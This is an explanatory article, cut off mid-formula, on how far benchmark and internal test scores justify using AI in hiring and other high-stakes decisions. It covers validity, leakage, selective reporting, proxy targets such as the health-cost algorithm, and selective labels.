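# Benchmark success as evidence for deploying AI in hiring and other high-stakes decisions

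## What does it mean for a hiring system to pass its tests?

An AI hiring system is software that scores, ranks or rejects job applicants based on their résumés, test answers or recordings of them speaking. Developers and employers usually defend such a system by citing its score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule. Hospitals rely on similar scores for software that helps choose which patients get treatment, and welfare offices do so for software that helps choose whom to investigate. How far a score justifies using a system depends on how people produced the score. The easiest way to see this is to follow one system from its first data to its first real applicants.

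### From old applications to a live screener

A hypothetical bank has hired 1,000 call-centre workers over five years. It still has their résumés, and a supervisor rated each worker after a year. The bank wants software that reads a new résumé and predicts whether a supervisor would rate the applicant "good". That rating is the system's target, the recorded quantity it learns to predict.

The developers set aside 200 of the 1,000 files. A learning algorithm uses the other 800 to adjust its numerical settings until its résumé scores fit the ratings as closely as possible. Anything in the text that tended to accompany good ratings can raise a score, such as a job title, a long stay with one employer, or a turn of phrase. The developers don't specify which of these are relevant to answering telephones.

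Next the developers run the finished system on the 200 files they kept out of its training, called the held-out test set. They held these files back because a system can do very well on its training files simply by memorising them. The system clears the pass mark the bank set in advance and goes live. Every new applicant now gets a score; those above a cut-off go to a recruiter, and the rest get a rejection by email. The test files all belong to people the bank hired, but from its first day the live system also scores people the bank would have turned away, for whom no ratings exist.

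Résumé rankers like this one are one kind of hiring tool. Some vendors score applicants on how they play short computer games; pymetrics, whose data *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) analyses, has done this for many employers at once. Other products score video interviews or conduct spoken interviews. Many employers buy no hiring product. Salim (2026) reports in *Nearly half of S’pore employers who use AI in HR do so* that large firms in Singapore tend to use specialist software and smaller ones general language models such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. A small firm that pastes résumés into a chatbot has no training files of its own and, unless it builds one, no held-out test. It has the model developer's scores on general benchmarks, which may have nothing to do with hiring.

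The newest systems do more than score candidates. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review of 40 representative works, reserves the term "recruiting agent" for a system that uses tools, keeps track of a case and adapts its next step to what it finds. Such an agent may search the web for candidates, compare them and draft a shortlist. The shortlist can look fine even though an earlier step went wrong, for instance because the agent relied on an outdated fact or missed half the suitable people.

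### What the numbers mean

Accuracy is the share of cases the system gets right. Suppose supervisors rated 120 of the 200 test hires "good" and 80 "not good." If the screener correctly identifies 90 of the 120 and 50 of the 80, it is right 140 times out of 200, an accuracy of 70%. That is only 10 percentage points better than a rule that calls everybody "good" without reading any résumés, which would be right 120 times, or 60%.

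Partly for this reason, developers often prefer the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that the system ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For example, if three good hires have scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two poor hires have 0.6 and 0.3, there are six pairs of one good and one poor hire. The good hire has the higher score in five of them (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The bank's test has 120 × 80 = 9,600 pairs, and the screener ranks the good hire higher in about 7,100, for an AUC of 0.74. The bank's pass mark was 0.70.

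The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged. It also gives every pair equal weight, although a bank that interviews the top 50 of 1,000 applicants cares mostly about the order near the top. It doesn't show where the cut-off lies or which applicants fall on either side of it.

Comparing outcomes between groups requires the selection rate, the share of each group that gets through. In its first month, the screener judges 600 men and 400 women and passes on 180 of the men (30%) and 84 of the women (21%). The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often, here 21/30, or 0.70. The American "four-fifths" rule of thumb treats a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. The impact ratio does not measure whether the system picks good staff, so a lottery would have a ratio close to 1 despite an AUC of about 0.5.

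### Who sets the test

A public benchmark uses cases that are available to outsiders, so a rival or sceptic can run the same test and compare results. Problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad have served this purpose for language models. In an internal benchmark, the system's developer or user chooses the cases, scoring rule or pass mark. For its internal test, the bank chose its own past hires as the cases, AUC as the metric and 0.70 as the pass mark. The screener would have failed with a pass mark of 0.75. It would also have failed if the bank had required an impact ratio of at least 0.80 and a trial run had produced the first month's figures.

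This freedom makes a developer's own test weaker evidence than the same score on an outsider's test. That doesn't mean the bank should have used a public benchmark instead, since a public benchmark may have little to do with the work the bank is hiring for. The bank can learn almost nothing about hiring call-centre staff from a high score on olympiad problems, whereas its own 200 files at least concern the right job.

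### What psychologists mean by validity

Psychologists have faced a version of this problem for more than a century, since people also dispute what intelligence test scores mean. They call this issue validity, and *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies the concept to AI evaluation. The paper starts by distinguishing a criterion, which can be observed directly, from a construct, which can only be measured indirectly. For example, the number of calls an employee resolves in a week is a criterion, while "being good with customers" is a construct.

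Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what people take it to measure. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of software that advises judges on which defendants will reoffend. Developers often train this software on records of re-arrest. Police arrest some racial groups more often than others for crimes that the groups commit at similar rates, so a model can predict re-arrest accurately but reoffending quite inaccurately. The bank runs the same kind of risk when it uses a supervisor's rating as its measure of good work.

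Criterion validity is the degree to which a score correlates with a relevant outcome. The bank's AUC of 0.74 is evidence of criterion validity, with the rating as the outcome. The evidence would be more convincing if the score also correlated with something the system never trained on, such as calls resolved or complaints received. Coston and colleagues cite an example from child welfare, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which estimates the risk that the authorities will later remove a child from home. Researchers found that its score also identified children with a heightened risk of emergency visits or hospital stays for injury, and they took this as support for using removal as a proxy for harm.

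Discriminant validity is the degree to which a score is unaffected by things that should not matter. Coston and colleagues note that psychologists struggled to achieve this when measuring social intelligence, because their scores rose and fell with mental alertness. The bank could check for the problem by changing the name, postcode or typeface on a résumé and seeing whether the score changes.

The most important idea for deployment, which comes from the psychologist Samuel Messick among others, is that a test's validity depends on how people interpret and use its scores, and on the consequences. Not every theorist agrees, but the main American professional standards for testing adopt this view. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of a system that solves olympiad problems. This is reasonable evidence that it can also solve linear algebra exercises from a textbook, but poor evidence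 that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert, though the score is the same in both cases. The bigger the gap between what someone measured and what they claim, the more evidence they need. For the bank, this means that "we validated the screener" is incomplete unless it also says what the score will be used for. The score might be good enough for deciding which résumés a recruiter reads first but not nearly good enough for rejecting people unread.

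Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought this way of thinking into the debate on algorithmic bias with *Measurement and Fairness*. As Coston and colleagues summarise it, they argue that turning an abstract quality into a measurable quantity itself affects how fair a system is. If the bank's supervisors mark down people with a foreign accent, a system that predicts their ratings perfectly will also mark those people down.

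### From a good score to a justified deployment

Four claims lie between the bank's 0.74 and a justified decision to let the screener reject people:

1. The score is accurate: the system predicts its target well on cases it has not seen.
2. It measures the right quality, which here means that supervisors' ratings reflect how well people do the job.
3. It holds for these applicants, the ones who apply now and to this employer, including those whom the old process would have turned away.
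4. Using it beats the alternative, once errors, costs and the effects on different groups all count.

On its own, the held-out test supports only the first claim. Supervisors may give higher ratings to staff who never complain. Applicants may start writing their résumés with chatbots, so that phrases that once distinguished careful people become common. A screener that does predict ratings could still do worse than a short structured interview (the same questions for everyone, scored in a fixed way). It could also do better than the bank's recruiters. If they would reach an AUC of 0.60 by skimming the same files, the screener's 0.74 is a large improvement, and its faults have to be weighed against theirs.

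The list has no separate entry for discrimination because it can enter almost anywhere, such as through biased ratings, a score that predicts well for men and badly for women, or a cut-off that excludes people without improving performance. Coston and colleagues treat fairness as a separate requirement but put validity first, because it is hard to judge whether a prediction is fair without knowing what it predicts. They also object to the usual pre-launch checklist, because checking whether the team has completed every step assumes that the system will launch. They want the team to ask first whether an algorithm belongs in this setting at all.

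Zhao and Wei draw a similar ladder of claims from the recruiting literature, matching each kind of test to the strongest claim it can support. They insist that a stronger claim requires new evidence, not a more persuasive reading of the old evidence. For example, an improvement on a company's private records is evidence about that prediction task but doesn't prove that hiring is better. None of the 40 works they coded established that a system could safely make the final employment decision. They chose those works to capture the main developments in the field and don't present them as a representative sample, so the finding applies only to that selection.

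A limited test still has value. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against discarding a benchmark because it fails to support the most ambitious claim someone has made for it. The bank's test supports the modest claim that the screener can predict, better than chance, how its supervisors rated people the bank had hired.

### The stakes, and how many employers use such tools

How much evidence to ask for depends on the consequences of an error. A decision is high-stakes when a mistake does serious harm that the person can do little to reverse. Detaining someone before trial and investigating a family for neglect are clear examples. Hiring is also high-stakes because most people depend on a job for their livelihood and rejected applicants seldom learn the reason. The European Union's AI Act accordingly lists certain recruitment systems as high-risk. The harm grows when many employers use the same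 vendor. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* found that when one vendor's models screened people for many employers, applicants were rejected everywhere they applied more often than if each employer had decided independently.

Employers sometimes treat the first screening as routine, even though it may be the only decision anyone makes about an applicant. Salim reports that the Singapore National Employers Federation polled 1,000 Singapore employers and collected nearly 3,000 uses of AI in human resources (HR). In 85% of them, a person still had to confirm the result. Where AI acted alone, the tasks were mostly high-volume or routine, and they included résumé screening.

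The most useful American figures on adoption come from a December 2025 survey by SHRM, the professional association for HR staff, of its research panel. HR departments used AI in 39% of organisations, and 27% of organisations used it for recruiting. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% had AI in HR, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. The sample is unweighted, and SHRM gives its size as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another, so the percentages are approximate. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with sales literature such as the *2026 Global AI in Hiring Report* from HireVue, an interview-software vendor, which describes AI as "now embedded".

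Other surveys give different figures because they cover different groups and different uses of AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, found that only 18% of American firms used AI in any business function around the turn of the year. Most firms are small, however, and the figure was 32% when weighted by employment. In the Singapore poll, 74% of employers used AI in HR, and about half of those used it for recruitment. Using AI in recruitment need not mean using it to judge applicants. Among British charity recruiters, the share who had ever used it in recruitment rose from 16% in 2025 to 30% in 2026, according to CharityJob (2026), and their leading uses included writing job descriptions and interview questions.

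Automatic filtering in general is older and more common than these figures suggest. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) cites a 2021 survey of executives in the United States, Britain and Germany. More than 90% of those whose firms had recruitment software used it to filter or rank applicants, and 88% agreed that qualified people are screened out because their résumés don't match the job description exactly.

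To know whether a new system has improved on the old way of hiring, employers need figures from before and after, and few seem to keep them. In the SHRM survey, 56% of HR professionals said they do not formally measure the success of their AI investments. In Britain, *Resourcing and talent planning report 2026* (Hogarth and McCartney, 2026) found that 19% of organisations measure the return on their recruitment spending, whether or not it involves AI.

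## Why is a developer's own test weak evidence?

The bank's screener judged 140 of its 200 test files correctly. Under good conditions, this supports the claim that it will be right about 70% of the time on further files of the same kind. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) sets out those conditions. The test files must have had no influence on the system, they must be independent random draws from the population the claim is about, and there must be enough of them for good and bad luck to roughly cancel out. A developer who picks the cases, runs the test and writes the report can break any of these conditions without noticing, and most such mistakes raise the score.

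### Easy and familiar cases

Developers choose which files go into the test, and they may be tempted to leave out the awkward ones. Suppose the bank's supervisors had used three grades, and the developers dropped everyone rated "average" because that grade seemed vague. The screener would only have to tell the best workers from the worst. Real applicants include many average people, so the actual task is harder. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, mention a study that made this mistake with a model for recognising autism. The study excluded borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose, so its results were probably better than a clinic could expect.

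A comparison with humans can also be too easy. In 2018 Microsoft announced that its software translated Chinese into English as accurately as people do. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), a study of AI products that failed, reports that outside researchers found the system did not match humans when the comparison used whole documents or expert translators.

An AI agent can pass some test cases by doing almost nothing. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a check that found flawed tasks in seven of ten popular benchmarks for AI agents. In one of those seven, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks, so a score of 45% on those tasks would be a poor result.

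Practice on similar questions also makes a test easier. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a model on different proportions of Arena data. Raising the proportion from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a separate test with similar questions. The model improved little on other tasks, so someone who saw only the ArenaHard result would greatly overestimate its improvement.

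### Choosing the yardstick afterwards

A developer can summarise the same 200 predictions with many different numbers. The bank's screener called 120 people "good", and supervisors gave 90 of them the same rating, so its favourable verdicts were right 75% of the time. Its accuracy was 70% and its AUC 0.74. It would also have turned away 80 people, 30 of whom supervisors rated "good", so 37.5% of its rejections would have been mistakes. All of these figures are correct. A vendor who sees them all before choosing which to publish will probably not lead with the share of mistaken rejections, though it matters most to applicants.

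The bank at least set its pass mark before the test. If it had chosen 0.70 after seeing the 0.74, the screener could not have failed. Princeton University's *REFORMS* is a checklist for studies using machine learning, agreed on by 19 researchers. It warns that researchers make many choices at their own discretion in such studies, each of which can change the conclusion, and asks them to state those choices precisely.

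Companies can also recommend a different confidence threshold after someone else's test goes badly. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's face recognition service, using the default setting, and it wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Amazon replied that police should set the threshold at 95% or 99%. But Raji and colleagues point out that Amazon had promoted the service with thresholds of 80% or 85%. At least one police customer said it did not know the default needed changing.

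### Reporting the best of many tries

Suppose the bank's developers build 20 versions of the screener and, unknown to them, each would judge about 70% of applicants correctly in the long run. They run every version on the 200-file test. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a test score and the long-run figure, is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 3.2 percentage points, so some versions will score 67% and others 73% by luck alone. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will on average score about 1.87 standard errors above 70%, or about 76%. With a pass mark of 75%, any one version would have a 7% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of the 20 passes would be about three in four.

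In practice the errors are correlated, because all 20 versions are scored on the same test. An odd résumé may cause every version to make a mistake, and an easy batch of files raises all their scores. This shared luck still distorts the reported score, but it favors no version, so picking the winner doesn't increase the distortion. If ρ is the correlation between any two versions' scores, the expected gain from picking the winner is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent errors.

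| Versions tried | Expected best score, independent errors | Expected best score, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 5 | 73.8% | 72.7% |
| 20 | 76.1% | 74.3% |
| 100 | 78.1% | 75.7% |

A larger test helps too. With 800 files the standard error halves, and the best of 20 independent versions would score about 73%.

Real versions usually differ in quality, so it makes sense to pick the top scorer. The mistake is to report its score as if the developers had built one system and tested it once. They could correct this by testing the winner on files not used to choose it, but the bank used all 200 files to make the choice.

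Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena, a live leaderboard, let a few companies test many versions of their models in private and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. To see how much scores vary by chance, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so the 17-point gap is ordinary noise, but a company that publishes the best of 27 scores can rank higher because of such noise. The comparison used a single pair of entries, and several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

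Outsiders ran the Arena and it still had this problem, so outside testing alone does not prevent it. Someone also has to keep a record of every attempt, so the first reform Singh and colleagues propose is a ban on withdrawing scores.

Developers can also be selective across benchmarks. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) quote Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks. Branford and Kraft also describe how OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and then cited its o3 model's score on it. OpenAI and Epoch AI, the company that made the benchmark, kept the funding quiet until the o3 announcement, and OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. This doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on them, but readers of the announcement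 lacked a fact they needed to judge the score.

### Leakage

Leakage happens when the data contain hints about the right answers that the system won't have in real use. If the bank's personnel office updates résumés after promotions, a file may list the job title "senior agent", which only well-rated staff receive. If someone left and came back, one copy of their résumé may be in the 800 training files and another in the 200 test files. The developers might also search all 1,000 files for the words that best separate good from poor workers before setting the test files aside, so the test files influence which words they choose. Or they might split five years of files at random, so that the system uses later hires to predict earlier ones, which no live system can do.

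Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews of machine learning from many sciences and found leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* page included 648 papers in 30 fields. One review of legal research found such errors in 156 of the 171 papers it examined. The totals don't give a rate for science as a whole, because the list only includes fields where someone looked for leakage. They are probably also too low, since most of the reviewers read the papers without checking the code.

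Kapoor and Narayanan checked the code in one field, the prediction of civil wars. Several papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex machine-learning models did far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. All of those papers had leakage. One had used stand-ins for the outcome as inputs, and others had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. After these errors were corrected, the complex models did not do meaningfully better than logistic regression.

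According to the Princeton page, nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers. An employer who has only a vendor's brochure is worse off than those readers, who could at least get the data and code.

### Training and test data from one source

A developer can avoid all of these mistakes and still have a test that covers too little. The bank's 800 training files and 200 test files come from the same branches, years and supervisors, so any local habit that helps the screener on the training files will also help it on the test files. Kapoor and Narayanan cite models that detected pneumonia in images from one hospital but did not carry over to another, because the hospitals produced their images in slightly different ways. Relying on such differences is a shortcut that raises a model's score on a test from the same source. Hospitals learned a similar lesson about the Epic sepsis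 model, which outside researchers tested only after it was in wide use.

Several companies may have built the parts of a single hiring product. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, describe products that combine one firm's résumé reader with another's ranking model and a cut-off that the employer sets. Each part may pass its maker's test while the combination treats some applicants unfairly. The vendor often can't see how its part performs at a particular employer, and the employer can't inspect the part.

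### Are published benchmarks any better?

An employer may not avoid these problems by relying on benchmarks that researchers have published. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts examine 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. For the rest, a reader can't easily tell whether a model scored higher because it was better or by chance.

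The test items had weaknesses too. In 12.3% of the benchmarks, all the items came from whatever datasets were easy to obtain, and fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Borrowed exam questions have hidden limits. For example, a mathematics exam that bans calculators has numbers that are easy to work with, so success on it is poor evidence about sums with awkward numbers. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Two reviewers each coded a sample of 46 papers and agreed only moderately, so these percentages are approximate.

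*Measuring what Matters* looked at how researchers build benchmarks, and *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) looked at whether the results agree. If two tests measure the same quality, they should rank models in much the same order, which psychologists call convergent validity. The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for the main analysis. Safety benchmarks with the same label, such as "bias" or "refusal", often agreed weakly, and some pairs had correlations near or below zero. Among capability benchmarks, tests of "reasoning" and tests of "knowledge" agreed with each other about as well as tests within each group did, so the two labels may not pick out different abilities.

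Developers releasing a commercial model often report only one bias benchmark, the model's accuracy on a test called BBQ. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked which of them is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't say. A model might answer "John" because it is sexist or because it reasons badly. Across the 53 models studied, rankings on BBQ accuracy matched rankings on reasoning tests more closely than they matched rankings on other bias tests. A small firm that pastes résumés into a chatbot and is reassured by the developer's bias score may be relying on a score that measures reasoning more than bias.

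Bias tests can be well made and still agree only weakly, because "bias" may cover several different things, as Desai and colleagues note. An employer would still have to find out which of those things a given test covers.

### What hiring vendors disclose

The most careful review of vendors' own evidence is now old. For *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019), Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues narrowed 322 recruitment companies down to 18 that used algorithms to assess applicants through questions, games or video. In April 2019 they read everything on those companies' websites, including white papers, and watched the webinars. Thirteen of the 18 gave no information about validation, and two others said only that they had done it. One vendor, Good&Co, published fairly rigorous studies of its personality questions but nothing similar for the algorithm that recommended people for "culture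 fit".

The vendors said more about bias. Fifteen mentioned it, seven discussed legal compliance or adverse impact (unequal selection rates between groups), and three of those seven cited the four-fifths rule. Raghavan and colleagues trace this emphasis to American law. Federal guidelines require an employer to validate a selection method only if it has an adverse impact. So a vendor that adjusts its model until groups pass at similar rates also frees its client from the legal duty to show that the model predicts anything. Clients may still ask for validation for commercial reasons.

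The vendors may have done more than they published, and their websites may have changed in the seven years since. More recent work does not suggest great improvement, though it includes no new count. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, still relies on studies from 2020 and 2023 when it discusses vendors' claims and secrecy. Sharma and Molamohammadi, reviewing the literature in April 2026, report that vendors' claims to reduce bias have little independent support, that independent audits are rare, and that employers often receive a high-level summary instead of detailed documentation.

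Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to get yearly bias audits and publish summaries. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite research that found only 5% of employers had posted the required reports. A study of 116 audits found missing demographic data and opaque methods.

### Does the product work at all?

Raji and colleagues see the same neglect of validation across AI policy. They argue that regulators and critics tend to assume a product does what its seller claims, and then debate whether it is fair or explainable. They think people should first establish whether the product works, because one that doesn't has no benefits to weigh against its harms and doesn't belong on the market. One of their examples is the auditing of hiring tools, where auditors mostly check the four-fifths rule and rarely mention validation.

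To show that the assumption often fails, they selected 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself failed and caused harm, drawing on a public database of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies. They sorted the causes into impossible tasks (such as reading criminality from a face), engineering faults, failures that appeared after deployment, and false or exaggerated claims.

The Educational Testing Service used voice recognition to find people who had sent someone else to take their English exam in Britain. It classified 58% of 58,459 tests as "invalid" and another 39% as "questionable". The British Home Office began cancelling visas without the expertise to check these results. Experts later disputed the method's error rate, with estimates from 1% to 30%.

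Because the researchers chose cases of failure, the 283 cases can't show how often AI products fail, and all of them predate today's much stronger language models. A product can also work for one use and not another. The advice to check first whether a product works still holds. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reprinted the list of failures in its discussion of general-purpose AI, and warned that some faults may appear only in real use. In hiring, a stronger model may summarise a résumé perfectly and still give scores unrelated to how good an applicant will be on the telephone.

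### What an internal test is good for

Developers still have good reasons to run their own tests. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 110 critiques, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues acknowledge that people see benchmarks as a cheap and quick way to check a model throughout its development. Benchmarks can be expensive, and OpenAI reportedly spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing for a high score on the ARC-AGI benchmark. But the bank can rerun its 200 files overnight after every change to the screener, and it can use confidential personnel records that it could hardly share with an outsider.

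Internal tests are most convincing when the result is bad. Nearly all the mechanisms above inflate scores, so a screener that can't reach an AUC of 0.60 on files its own developers chose is unlikely to do better elsewhere. Dropping it at that stage loses little and harms no applicant. A high score is harder to interpret because it can come from a good system or from a test that inflates scores.

Even a failed test can mislead. A version that is right 78% of the time in the long run would, by chance, miss a 75% pass mark in about 13% of tests on 200 files. A poor target can also make the better system lose. If the target is a set of prejudiced ratings, a screener that predicted real performance would score worse than one that copied the prejudice.

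The test also gradually becomes weaker evidence as developers reuse it. Each time they adjust the screener after looking at its mistakes on the 200 files, those files help to build it and stop being a fair sample of files it has never seen. Kapoor and Narayanan note that engineers often check for leakage by trying a product on a small scale in real use, where the leaked hints are missing. This check would be slow for the bank, because its supervisors don't rate new workers until the end of their first year.

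## Does the system predict what the employer needs to know?

Suppose the bank's developers make none of these mistakes, and a test on fresh files confirms the AUC of 0.74. The screener can then predict fairly well how supervisors will rate the people the bank hires. But the bank wants to know who will serve its callers well. The rating is a proxy target, a measurable stand-in for how well an employee serves callers. A test that treats the rating as the right answer can't show where ratings differ from actual service, even if the AUC is 1.

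### What the usual hiring targets record

Past hiring decisions are the easiest prediction target to get data for, because every employer has them. They reflect recruiters' preferences, including their prejudices, but don't show how the people they favored later performed.

Supervisor ratings at least come after someone has done some work. But Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee point out in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) that ratings also reflect people's tasks, their supervision and how the employer evaluates them. At the bank, an agent who takes the angriest callers on the night shift may get a lower rating than an equally good colleague who works mornings.

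Tenure, or how long someone stays, is easy to measure and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But good workers leave for better jobs, and bad ones stay if no manager dismisses them. Mukundan and colleagues imagine an employer that accurately predicts an applicant will leave soon, takes this as a sign of poor diligence, and rejects the applicant. The prediction doesn't support that conclusion, since people also leave because of working conditions and outside offers. If the bank only wants to spend less on training replacements, tenure may be a good target.

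Job platforms can also train systems to predict which profiles recruiters will click on or contact. Data on clicks is plentiful, but it reflects recruiters' first impressions. Recruiters also tend to click on profiles near the top of the list, so the data partly reflects the platform's own earlier rankings.

Developers of interview software often test it by measuring how closely its scores match the scores people gave the same recorded answers. High agreement shows that the software could stand in for those raters, but not that the raters could tell who would do the job well. If the raters share a prejudice, software that reproduces it will be rated as more accurate.

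More data of the same kind won't solve this. If morning agents get higher ratings, they may be more skilled or have easier callers, and both explanations can fit the bank's files equally well. The bank would need a different kind of evidence, which it could get, for example, by rotating agents between shifts.

Some prediction targets are much better founded. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Doctors define the disease clinically, it leaves visible signs in the retina, and eye specialists supplied the reference answers. Few hiring targets match what the employer wants this closely.

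### A health system that predicted cost instead of need

The clearest measured case of a bad proxy target comes from American health care. Hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are limited, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. Such software scores roughly 200 million people a year, by industry estimates.

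For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained one such product's inputs, target and scores, along with the patients' medical records. Outsiders rarely get all of these. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and it asked doctors to consider those who scored above the 55th.

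The software predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year and did not use race as an input. The researchers compared its scores with how ill the patients were. Among patients with scores at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

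The gap arose because hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. With the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distance from care, distrust of doctors and doctors' own attitudes can all reduce the care people receive. A system that predicts cost accurately will therefore underestimate Black patients' needs.

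Comparing the algorithm's predictions with patients' costs could not reveal this. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who compared predicted with actual costs separately for each race would have found little wrong. The industry tested its products in much the same way. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged them on how well they predicted cost.

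To measure the effect on patients, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients being swapped were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which aren't known in advance, so a real product would probably achieve less. The researchers also trained three new models in the same way on different targets, and looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

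| Target of the model | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in its top 3% | Black patients in its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models differ by less than five percentage points on the usual measures of prediction, so a developer could have defended using any of them. But the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first model to the last.

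Doctors made the final enrolment decisions but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers then suggested a target that combined health with cost, without changing the data or the training method. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

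Cost was an understandable choice, because the programme existed partly to save money and sicker patients do cost more on average. Obermeyer and colleagues say the same problem can arise in hiring, where systems predict employment decisions or supervisor ratings affected by racial and gender bias.

The hospital wants to know who would benefit from the programme, and even illness is only a stand-in for that. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes an American scheme that predicted how long people would claim unemployment benefit and required those with high scores to attend employment and training services. The model improved on earlier ones, but its predictions were generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

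### The applicants nobody hired

Even with a better target, the bank would know only how the people it hired performed, and it didn't hire them at random. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels.

Suppose 10,000 people applied over the five years in which the bank hired its 1,000 workers, and 2,000 of the applicants had been out of work for more than a year. Recruiters distrusted such gaps and hired only 40 of these 2,000, each warmly recommended by a current employee. Supervisors rated 32 of the 40 "good" (80%), compared with 568 of the other 960 hires (59%). The recommendations don't appear in the résumés, so the screener learns to associate a long gap with good performance.

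The held-out test seems to confirm this. About 8 of its 200 files belong to people with a gap, and 6 or so of those have good ratings. When the bank starts using the screener, it gives high scores to all applicants with a gap, though hardly any of them have a recommendation. If only 40% of applicants with a gap would do well, the screener is favoring a group that does worse than the rest. The bank can't see this in its test files because its recruiters had already rejected the applicants whose performance would have shown it.

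If recruiters had never hired anyone without a degree, the files would contain no evidence about such people, but the screener would still give each of them a score.

Coston and colleagues say developers commonly train and test a model on the same selected group as if it represented everyone. They cite research on consumer loans in which differences in prediction between groups looked notably smaller among approved applicants than among all applicants. Research on police stops in New York found that a model could have equal error rates across groups among the people police had stopped, but significantly unequal error rates among all residents.

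### Correcting for a narrow range of scores

Selection can also make a good screener look worse than it is. Psychologists usually express criterion validity as a correlation, r, which is 0 when score and outcome have no linear relationship and 1 when they rise together perfectly. If the bank hires only people with high scores, those people differ little in score, and luck or circumstances may account for most of the differences in their work. Psychologists call this range restriction. Their standard correction, which goes back to Karl Pearson in 1903, estimates the correlation among all applicants:

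R = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

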